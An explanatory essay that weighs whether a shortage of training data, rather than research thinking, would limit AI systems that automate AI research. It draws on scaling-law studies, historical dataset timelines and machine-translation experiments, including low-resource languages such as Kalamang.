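# Would data, rather than thinking speed, limit automated AI research?

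## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems, such as writing training code, proposing and running experiments, interpreting the results, and preparing data. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, found that frontier AI companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones. If the trend continues, AI systems will one day supply far more research thinking than people do now. How much faster would AI then improve?

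One side expects automated AI research to make years of progress in months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' scenario, in which AI takes over its own research, produces the training material for its successors within a few months, and can transform the world less than a year later. The other side holds that AI progress is limited mostly by data, and the experience it records, rather than by thinking, and expects the same changes to take five years, twenty, or longer. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that getting good at most things requires practice on real problems, which a data centre lacks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data will slow the process but denies that it will stop progress from accelerating.

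Evidence about current systems has not settled the question. At the workshop, which brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, Toner and colleagues found two clusters of opinion, and people in each could explain away whatever seemed to count against their view. Someone who expects slow progress points to a task that models still fail at, and someone who expects fast progress replies that better tools will soon fix the failure. Fields in which AI has already improved a great deal provide better evidence, because one can ask what raised performance there.

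### How a model learns

A model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a huge number of times. Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts a text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to mark the predictions. Later stages use demonstrations of good work, and also practice through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An RL environment is a simulated task for this practice, which Transformer likens to a video game that the model can replay perhaps billions of times. A verifier is a program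 that checks answers automatically, for example by running computer code through a set of tests.

All this takes compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common approximation for pretraining is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and twice the text would need twice the compute. The relation between the amount of training data and the model's error is the learning curve. It usually flattens: the same extra amount of text helps less the more the model has already seen.

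### What research uses up

AI research uses researchers' thinking, compute and data, and collecting or generating the data is part of the research job. Toner and colleagues divide the labour roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results. Engineers write and debug code, monitor running experiments, build simulated environments, and collect and generate datasets.

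Most compute goes into internal research and producing data rather than the final training run of a new model, according to Transformer, and some guesses put data generation alone at around 20%. Experiments use so much compute because ideas are hard to judge without testing them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many software ideas that look good in small models but fail in large ones.

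How much extra thinking helps depends on whether it can replace other inputs. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other. For example, a researcher who thinks hard enough to pick the one experiment worth running out of ten saves the compute that the other nine would have used. Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. In a bakery, for example, a second baker adds little when the only oven is full.

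Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes the complementary case, in which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent thinking and coding and four waiting for data. If AI does the thinking and coding a thousand times faster, the six months shrink to a little over four hours, but the project still takes about four months. It is two and a half times faster overall, and another thousandfold gain in thinking speed would save only those few hours. Data is now the bottleneck, meaning the input whose scarcity limits the project's speed.

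Complementary inputs do not always limit each other so tightly. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example, based on a standard economic formula, in which compute and thinking are mild complements. In that example, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software work by a high but finite limit of about thirtyfold. The bottleneck can also change. Anthropic has run experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that look for ways to make other AI systems behave as intended. In those experiments, proposing and carrying out ideas became easy, and the bottleneck was increasingly the lack of a good test to tell which ideas worked.

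### What data work is, and what data can lack

Data curation means choosing, filtering, cleaning, mixing and writing the examples on which a model trains. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was trained mostly on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that by 2025, the makers of open text collections were scraping the whole web and training a small model to predict which pages would improve the main model's performance.

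Labelling means having people attach the right answer, a score or a demonstration to an example. Companies once bought this work mainly from crowds of online workers and now turn more to specialists. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from.

Real-world feedback is information about success that comes only from acting in the world and waiting for the result. For example, an AI can't learn from reading alone whether a new medicine slows ageing, and might have to wait 60 years to find out. *Data-Driven Automation*, an economic model, treats data in general somewhat similarly, as specific to particular tasks and accumulating as a by-product of economic activity, though data from one task can also make another more productive.

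Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, in quantity, quality and coverage, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

- Quantity is more of the same data. The cook has forty stew recipes and gets forty more. For a language model, this could be more articles like those in Wikipedia.
- Quality is better examples of the same skills. A professional rewrites the stew recipes and explains at each step what can go wrong. The counterpart is an expert's worked solution to a hard mathematics problem, or simply the removal of bad pages.
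- Coverage is data on skills not yet represented. The shelf has nothing on bread, and further stew recipes will not help. A model may likewise have seen thousands of finished spreadsheets and never the steps by which an analyst builds one.

Coverage is the least obvious of these, because a subject can have a lot written about it and still have little text that shows the work being done. People have written a great deal about negotiating, running companies and winning elections, but little of it records the task step by step as someone performs it. Reed compares training on such writing to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Computer code is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

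### Software progress, sample efficiency and r

Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. If last year's method needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and this year's needs 10²³, the compute efficiency gain is 10. A company that still uses 10²⁴ FLOP can then train a model as capable as the old method would have produced with 10²⁵, so researchers say its "effective compute" is 10²⁵ FLOP.

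Many writers call this "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI thinks the name is misleading because better data may account for most of it. This matters because forecasts of what automated researchers could do often project past software progress forward. If much of that progress came from data, the forecasts also project forward the work of the people who found, filtered and wrote the data. The measure can also overstate the compute saved when developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, because the usual accounting counts only the small model's compute.

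Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill level. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. A method can save compute without improving sample efficiency. For example, a model design that does fewer calculations per word may still need just as many words of training data.

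The returns to research, r, measure how much compute efficiency improves as research effort accumulates. When the total research effort to date doubles, compute efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to the power r, so r is 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

A toy example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows why it matters whether r is above or below 1. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six, four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen, and progress slows down. Suppose instead that each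 doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the second takes three. Two researchers write those in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If these patterns continue, r settles at about 0.6 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating one. A software intelligence explosion is this kind of acceleration, with AIs improving AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

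In the toy example, nobody waits for data. If every doubling required a month of recordings from experts or of driving on real roads, no doubling could take less than a month, however many researchers the chips could run. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI similarly criticize the standard model for setting no hard limit on how much research can go on in parallel, when real experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come in sequence. They add that an intelligence explosion might look less likely if better data turned out to explain most software progress.

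### Much data work is thinking

Whether that last inference holds depends on how the data got better. Somebody had to think of using Reddit votes as a filter and test whether it helped, so data and thinking are not entirely separate sources of progress. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose remark appears in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, observed that many past improvements in training text look like things automated researchers could find by training models on different selections and seeing which does best. If so, progress could speed up rapidly even if most of it has come from data so far.

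AI already does some of this work. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have made alone. The AI company Hugging Face let an AI agent choose the training data for a small model that answers questions about images, and the agent's best mixture beat the one the company's researchers had built. But each training experiment took about 38 hours, while the agent could work for at most two hours at a time. Faster thinking would have done little to shorten the project, though more or faster chips might have.

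The useful distinction is between data work that an AI can do alone and data work that depends on people. An AI can write filters, grade documents, and invent mathematics problems and keep those whose answers pass a verifier, all at its own speed and limited only by the available compute. It depends on people when the work requires knowledge that only they have or records that their employers own. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for AI developers, told Transformer that tasks for training models to resist malicious instructions require expert attackers, and that there are only so many of the best. More AIs would not increase the number of these experts, although AI might help them do more in each hour.

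Elapsed time is the hardest limit to overcome by thinking. In many fields, even the best experts have to learn by trial and error, using the result of one experiment to design the next, which Toner and colleagues call serial experimentation. A cleverer researcher may need fewer rounds, and simulations or automated laboratories can shorten some of them, but how much this helps varies by field. The limits also change as models improve. For example, labels that only people could supply ten years ago may now be routine work for a model.

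### Three questions for every case

Past progress in any field of AI can help to answer the following:

1. What happened when data changed and the method stayed fixed?
2. What happened when the method or the amount of thinking changed and the data stayed fixed?
3. Who or what did the data work, and could an AI have done it?

An ideal experiment would answer the opening two questions together. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes close in design. It reports on models trained with different combinations of representative training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Comparing models that share a recipe isolates the effect of the text, and vice versa. These effects are seldom so easy to separate in the historical record, because compute usually grew at the same time and a new method may help only once there is enough data. In that case, the gain comes from the combination and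 can't be divided between method and data. "Thinking" here means both researchers' work to devise better methods and test-time compute, which is the compute a trained model uses on a problem before it answers.

Even perfect answers to both questions would leave the dispute open, because a large effect of data is consistent with either side's view. If a tenfold gain came from a better filter for web pages, an automated researcher could probably have found that filter sooner. If the same gain came from ten years of driving on public roads, a million automated researchers might have saved some of those years by choosing better what to record, but they would still have needed cars on the road.

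## Two studies that compare several fields at once

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good training data, rather than of algorithms, may have held back many major AI breakthroughs. As evidence, Wissner-Gross took six well-publicized advances and compared the date when researchers first proposed the key algorithm with the date when the key dataset became available.

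| Advance | Key algorithm | Key dataset | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: speech recognition, described as human-level | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 1991 | 10 | 3 |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 1983 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 14 | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic- and Chinese-to-English translation | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
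| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 2010 | 20 | 1 |
| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet recognizes objects at near-human level | Convolutional neural network, 1989 | ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, 2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2015: Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning, 1992 | Arcade Learning Environment, a set of over 50 games, 2013 | 23 | 2 |
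| Average | | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

An advance that needs several ingredients can't happen until the last one is available. The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three, so data seems to have usually come last. Wissner-Gross inferred that many key algorithms may already be published but unused, and that a deliberate effort to build datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than work on algorithms alone. If so, automated researchers who only invented algorithms would be adding to a stock of algorithms that still lack the datasets they need.

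### How well the dates support the claim

Six cases are very few, and Wissner-Gross chose them knowing that they had succeeded. The table therefore could not include a dataset that researchers worked on for decades without a breakthrough.

The two sets of dates also follow different rules. Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm by its earliest ancestor, even though five of the six systems used a later variant. But he dated some datasets by their latest version. For example, he counted Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them in 2010, although they included Wikipedia, which had existed since 2001.

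For GoogLeNet, the wait depends heavily on which algorithm is treated as key. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, compares it mainly with the network that had won the same image recognition contest in 2012. If that network is the key algorithm, the wait falls from 25 years to 2, and the average for all six advances falls from 18.2 years to 14.3. The average wait for algorithms is still more than five times that for datasets, so the conclusion holds. But it would probably not hold if every algorithm were dated by the newest variant its system needed, because most of the long waits would disappear. GoogLeNet's own design, for example, was new in 2014.

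Szegedy and colleagues credited recent progress in image recognition mainly to new ideas and better network designs. The leading entries in the 2014 contest used no new sources of data, and GoogLeNet was much more accurate than the 2012 winner with a twelfth as many parameters. Szegedy and colleagues designed GoogLeNet, so they may overrate the importance of design, but the data did stay almost the same while the method changed.

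The speech entry has a bigger problem, because machines did not match people in 1994. *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) tested both on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and found that people got 2.6% of words wrong and machines 12.6%. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made over ten times as many errors as people on clearly read speech, and did worse still on spontaneous speech. A Microsoft team reported parity on telephone conversations only in 2016, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues), but IBM researchers replied in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that careful transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft had measured for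 people.

Moving only the speech advance to 2016 raises the average wait in the original table to 21.8 years for algorithms and 6.3 for datasets. The wait for algorithms is then about three and a half times as long as the wait for datasets, down from nearly seven times. The later date also changes the explanation for the speech advance. Switchboard, a large collection of recorded telephone conversations, had been available since the 1990s, and Xiong and colleagues attributed their result mainly to newer kinds of neural network and ways of training and combining them.

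Some of the datasets were also the tests researchers used to judge success. ImageNet supplied both the training photographs and the contest, and the Arcade Learning Environment was the set of games on which DeepMind's program had to match people. A short gap between the release of such a dataset and a success on it therefore partly reflects how quickly researchers learn to do well on a new test.

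Compute is missing from the table. It grew every year, so it has no single arrival date, but it could still have been the last ingredient. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the team's 1988 chess machine examined about 700,000 positions a second, while the one that beat Kasparov averaged 126 million in its longer searches, 180 times as many. The team had used the database of grandmaster games since 1991, including in the 1996 match that Deep Blue lost. Before the rematch, they more than doubled the number of chess chips and spent most of their time on the formula that scores a position. The paper calls search and this formula critical and lists the database among the other factors. The team also needed experts, since several improvements to the formula corrected weaknesses that had shown up against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

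### The same claim for language models

The AI researcher Jack Morris made a similar argument in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris ties each of four breakthroughs on the way to current language models to a source of data that developers had not yet used at scale:

- Deep neural networks took off in 2012 by learning from ImageNet.
- The transformer, the network design behind most language models, appeared in 2017 and led to training on text from the whole web.
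- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Morris dates to 2022, let models learn from people's judgements of which answers are good.
- Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, learn from verifiers such as calculators and the compilers that process computer code.

Morris argues that the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that if nobody had invented the transformer, another design would have learned from the web. As an example, the article describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a very different design until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

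The example shows that two good designs can learn about equally much from one dataset, but that getting the second design to that point took a year of research. The dates of the last breakthrough also run in the opposite order from those in Wissner-Gross's table. Calculators and compilers existed for decades before anyone used them as a source of feedback to train a reasoning model, because doing so required a suitable method and models good enough to get some answers right. Data and ideas look like complements here, and calling the breakthrough "new data" leaves out the new method.

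### Learning curves in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, varied the amount of data directly instead of inferring its importance from dates. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field they trained leading models of the time on random subsets of a large training set, roughly doubling the subset's size at each step. For each subset they looked for the best-performing model size and measured that model's error on a separate, fixed set of examples. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips (GPUs).

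With very little data the models could only guess. Image models, for instance, learned almost nothing useful from fewer than about 25 photographs per category. Beyond that point, the error in every field followed a power law:

error = a × m^b

Here m is the amount of data, a sets the height of the learning curve, and b, a negative number, sets its steepness. Under this law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. The next table gives the exponents that Hestness and colleagues report and two columns calculated from them.

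| Field and model | Measure of error | b | Data needed to halve the error | Data that a 10% cut in error is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times | 2.3 times |
| Language, word by word (LSTM) | Prediction loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times | 4.9 times |
| Language, word by word (recurrent highway network) | Prediction loss | −0.070 | 20,000 times | 4.5 times |
| Language, letter by letter | Prediction loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times | 3.1 times |
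| Images | Wrong category | −0.309 | 9 times | 1.4 times |
| Images | Prediction loss | −0.350 | 7 times | 1.4 times |
| Speech (Deep Speech 2) | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| Speech (attention model) | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 10 times | 1.4 times |

The LSTM and the recurrent highway network are older network designs that process text in order and keep a running memory of it. Prediction loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the right answer.

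In translation, doubling the data cuts the error by about 8.5%, since 2^−0.128 is about 0.915. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.128), or about 225, times as much data. The training set had 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences, so half the error would take about a billion pairs. A better method that cuts the error by 10% is equivalent to having (1/0.9)^(1/0.128), or about 2.3, times as much data. Seven such methods would more than halve the error without new data, if each still cut the remaining error by 10% when added to the others.

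When a learning curve is flat, more data therefore helps little, which makes good ideas more valuable. Matching a 10% improvement from a new idea takes 1.4 times as much data in speech and almost five times as much in word-by-word language modelling. This is easy to miss because a flat curve also looks like proof that a field is short of data.

The exact factors are unreliable. The exponent of −0.128 is a projection from the best models at each amount of data. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size of the translation model fixed, they got steeper curves, with exponents of −0.30 and −0.36, that levelled off above zero as the model ran out of capacity. Real tasks also contain some error that no amount of data can remove, such as error from ambiguous or mislabelled examples. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, so halving a language model's loss may be impossible however much data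 it has.

The shares were random samples of one dataset, so the experiments measured only the effect of data quantity, not of quality or coverage. Hestness and colleagues suggested that filtering or otherwise altering the data might improve on the power law, but left this to later work.

### Whether better methods steepen the curve

Hestness and colleagues found that better models lowered the curve without making it steeper. The two speech models had almost the same exponent, though they work differently. In letter-by-letter language modelling, a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters) lowered the error by about 5% and left the exponent nearly unchanged. But the team tested only one family of models in translation and one in images, so the evidence for this finding comes only from speech and language modelling, and from networks that predate the widespread use of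 transformers.

If the finding held everywhere, each new idea would help as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, whatever the dataset's size. Adding data would be the more dependable way to improve models, since Hestness and colleagues thought new model designs depended on unreliable inspiration. But the finding doesn't limit the number of ideas, and automated researchers might find many of them.

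A method that steepened the curve would help more. Suppose two translation methods perform equally well today, one with an exponent of −0.128 and the other with −0.15. With ten times today's data, the steeper method would match what the other could do with about 15 times today's data. With a thousand times today's data, it would match what the other could do with about 3,300 times.

Later work on translation partly agrees with the Baidu team. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and transformer–LSTM hybrids on up to 512 million sentence pairs, and an exponent of about −0.28 fitted them all. Filtering bad sentence pairs out of web data did not change the exponent. According to their fitted curves, text cleaned with the better of two filters performed as well as about 1.8 times as much unfiltered text, as long as data rather than model size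 was the limit. Replacing human translations with machine-made ones did flatten the curve, changing the exponent to about −0.19, so that doubling the data cuts the error by 12% instead of 18%. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also found that switching to another dataset can strongly change the exponent. The kind of data may therefore affect how steep the curve is even where the model design doesn't.

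Other results contradict the claim about model design. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, made transformers deeper partway through training. To match them, a standard transformer would have needed 1.55 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they project 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP. These results relate error to compute, with model size and data growing together, so they do not directly refute a claim about data alone. A closer counterexample is work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, cited in *Coupled Scaling* (2026), on models that predict the forces between atoms. Building the symmetries of the physical problem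 into the model changed the exponents for both data and compute.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, defend a version of the older view for current language models. They argue that general features of these models fix the exponent for data at about −1/3, while the design and the data change only the height of the curve. In support they cite Chinchilla, a set of language model experiments from 2022, for which the original estimate was −0.28 and a later refit gave −0.37. These exponents look far steeper than the −0.066 from 2017, partly because they describe only the loss above the floor that no model can beat. At −1/3, halving that part of the loss takes about eight times the data. They also propose, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that the number of training steps matters more than the amount of fresh text once a dataset is large and varied enough, so that reusing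 data could replace some new data.

The dispute affects how large automated researchers' experiments would need to be. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that if all curves in a field are equally steep, the design that wins on a small dataset will also win on a large one, so people or automated systems can search for better designs with small experiments. If steepness varies, a small experiment can miss a method whose advantage appears only at scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) gives a possible example. In a simplified mathematical model, a more sophisticated optimizer raised the steepness from about 0.12 to 0.31, so error fell faster as models grew. The paper leaves open whether large language models would benefit in the same way, and finding out would take large training runs.

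## Machine translation

In machine translation, researchers can vary data and thinking separately. They can change how many translated sentences a system learns from, or how long a model thinks before it translates.

Around 1990, IBM researchers built the first successful translation systems that learned from data. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French, to estimate how often each English word corresponded to each French one. Later systems did the same with short phrases and joined the most probable translations into a sentence. From about 2014, neural networks that read the whole sentence before translating it began to replace these systems. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) reports that general language models now match or beat specialized translation systems for widely used languages, largely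 because the web holds so much good text in those languages.

All of these systems rely, directly or indirectly, on human translators. Developers got paired sentences (a sentence and its translation) from parliaments, the United Nations, multilingual websites and Bible translations, and paid translators where little else existed. Most of the translators were working for other purposes, so developers got most of the data almost free. Researchers call languages with little of this material low-resource.

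### Letting a model think for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, or thinking tokens, before it answers, so experimenters can control how much it thinks. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) tested 12 such models on literary, biomedical and other texts, with limits of up to 2,000 thinking tokens. For general-purpose models, translation quality rose slightly over about the first 100 tokens and then stayed almost flat. xAI's Grok-3-Mini offers only low and high effort, and switching to high changed its average scores by less than a tenth of a point out of 100.

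The team also made eight of the models reason for longer by inserting the word "wait" when a model was about to stop. This added roughly 100 to 300 tokens of reasoning, and 55 of 64 quality scores fell, most of them by a small amount. A few scores rose slightly, including some for the largest of the eight models.

Extra thinking did help in two situations. Three of the models had trained on sentences full of metaphors, and on similar sentences their scores rose until about 500 thinking tokens, when the models stopped thinking without being cut off. On whole literary documents, which their training had not covered, the same models kept using extra tokens but did not consistently improve. Thinking also helped mid-sized models revise their own drafts. Without it, their revisions were often no better than the drafts and sometimes worse.

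Zebaze and colleagues found much the same for direct translation. They had six models translate from English into ten languages with and without thinking, and the difference was usually less than half a point on a 25-point error scale.

These results have limits. The models with published weights had at most 32 billion parameters, all of them date from 2025 or earlier, and programs rather than people graded the translations. Li and colleagues' texts were mostly in English, Chinese and a few other major languages.

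Tests of newer models show more benefit from reasoning. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS, had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three of the smaller models tested also graded how much of the meaning survived, and their average grades agreed well with those of professional linguists. In each of 27 comparisons, a model scored higher with reasoning than without it, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

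The choice of sentences may partly explain the difference, since these scores come from the 50 hardest of 100. Models seldom mistranslated numbers or idioms in these tests. More often, they lost an implied meaning or failed to preserve who did what, as when "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". Avoiding such errors requires inference, which thinking can provide.

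*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports less consistent results. In widely used languages, reasoning models often did about as well as their non-reasoning counterparts, but they did worse on informal text. Some comparisons suggested that thinking helps most in low-resource languages. But Gemma-4-31B, a recent Google model, did as well or better overall without thinking, and the advantage of not thinking was clearest in those languages.

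Even the more favourable estimate of the gain from thinking is small compared with the differences between languages. In Burkert and colleagues' tests, the average score was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. German's share is about 60,000 times Fijian's, so a straight line between the two gives about 0.12 points for each tenfold increase in text. At that rate, thinking would raise scores about as much as having 2.5 times the text.

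That figure is very rough, because languages with little text online may also be harder to translate from English, and because web text is only one source of data. Maltese has one of the smallest shares of web text but scores about 0.74, probably because it is an official language of the European Union and so has many carefully made translations.

### Translating a language the model has never seen

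Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web, but linguists have documented it in a 500-page grammar book and a dictionary. In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put this material into language models' prompts and found that the models could then translate Kalamang to some extent. This looked like a case of thinking replacing data, because the models seemed to work out translations by applying the written rules of the language.

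In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested that interpretation by separating the book's paired example sentences from its grammar explanations. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how many words and character sequences they shared with a human translation.

| Material in the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
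|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Pairs with a word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book scored 0.7 points higher than the better version of the pairs for translation into Kalamang, and 0.3 points lower than the better version for translation into English. The explanations alone scored 7 to 8 points below the plain pairs. In Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew somewhat, the pairs alone also did about as well as the whole book or better.

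The +0.7 understates the rest of the book's contribution, because adding it to the plain pairs raised scores for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. The word-by-word analysis also contains grammatical information, since it labels the role of each part of a word. Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book did no better than its vocabulary predicted. Grammar did help the model tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it was provided as a compact list of the language's features.

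Stronger models get much higher scores, but still gain little from the explanations. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a similar measure. The model scored 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar only, 56.7 with the pairs only and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the pairs therefore gained 1.5 points, which is well within the margin of error.

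In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use such materials and then removed them one at a time. Scores for translation into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the paired sentences, and 1.5 without the grammar passages. Each prompt contained only two short grammar passages, so this was a weaker test of the grammar than giving the model the whole book. GPT-4.1 is the strongest model in any of these experiments, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the best current models may benefit more from a grammar.

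Shaw and colleagues also tested a linguist on Kanuri, which has nearly ten million speakers in and around Nigeria but little digital text. The linguist, who did not know the language, translated 102 English sentences into it with a grammar and a dictionary, analysing each sentence, looking up the words and consulting the relevant rules. The linguist scored 19.3. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the dictionary and paired sentences, and 17.7 with the dictionary and the whole grammar. Native speakers almost always found translations by fellow native speakers more natural than the linguist's or the model's.

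A trained expert working carefully from the same kind of material did no better than the model. This suggests the material limited them both, although the test involved only one linguist.

### Finding and paying translators

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) describes a family of translation models from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. The researchers compared each language's translation quality with its number of paired texts, most of which were single sentences. Quality improved noticeably at about 40,000 pairs, roughly the amount in one Bible plus another source, and again at about a million.

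The exceptions show that factors other than quantity also matter. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs did well, apparently because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. A few with more than a million did badly, perhaps because the text was poor or covered too few subjects. The Bible is the main source of pairs for many languages, and its style is often old and formal. The broadest tests also use the Bible, so their results are a weaker guide to everyday translation.

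Several projects have therefore paid for small, varied sets. Meta's NLLB-Seed contains about 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia in each of 39 languages. Google's SMOL contains sentences and short documents that people translated from English into more than 100 languages, and Meta's newer MeDLEy covers 108 languages that have very little data. Even a few hundred pairs can help a lot. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the Kalamang book's pairs, and adding 400 more raised its score by 4.5 points for translation into Kalamang and 8.3 points for translation into English.

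Such sets need not be expensive by the standards of AI companies. If translators charged 15 cents a word, 6,000 sentences of 20 words would cost $18,000 per language, or about $126 million for all 7,000 languages.

Finding the translators is harder. According to Alastruey and colleagues, the older people who speak an endangered language best often know a national language such as Spanish rather than English, while younger people who know English are often less fluent in the endangered language. The team therefore let people translate from other major languages too. It also had to explain the context of each passage, because the English word "you", for instance, can mean one person or several.

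Meta's models roughly doubled the number of languages that AI understands reasonably well, from about 200 to over 400. They can at least partly translate from about 1,600 languages, and can translate into about 1,200. Versions with one to eight billion parameters match or beat a general-purpose model with 70 billion. The team changed the data and the training methods together, so the gains cannot be credited to data alone.

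General models have improved in these languages as well. Burkert and colleagues tested models released between 2024 and mid-2026. Across those release dates, the average score for the ten languages with the least data rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The amount of web text in these languages probably grew much less over the two years. Larger models, better methods and newly made data may all have contributed.

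### Pairs made by machines

Models can also produce translation pairs. The standard technique is back-translation, which Rico Sennrich and colleagues introduced for neural systems in 2016. Suppose a developer wants to translate English into Xhosa, a South African language, and has a lot of Xhosa text but few translations. A Xhosa-to-English model first turns the text into rough English, and the English-to-Xhosa model then trains on the resulting pairs. It learns to write from genuine Xhosa, even though the English it reads contains mistakes. Alastruey and colleagues used about 135 million back-translated sentences in more than 2,000 languages.

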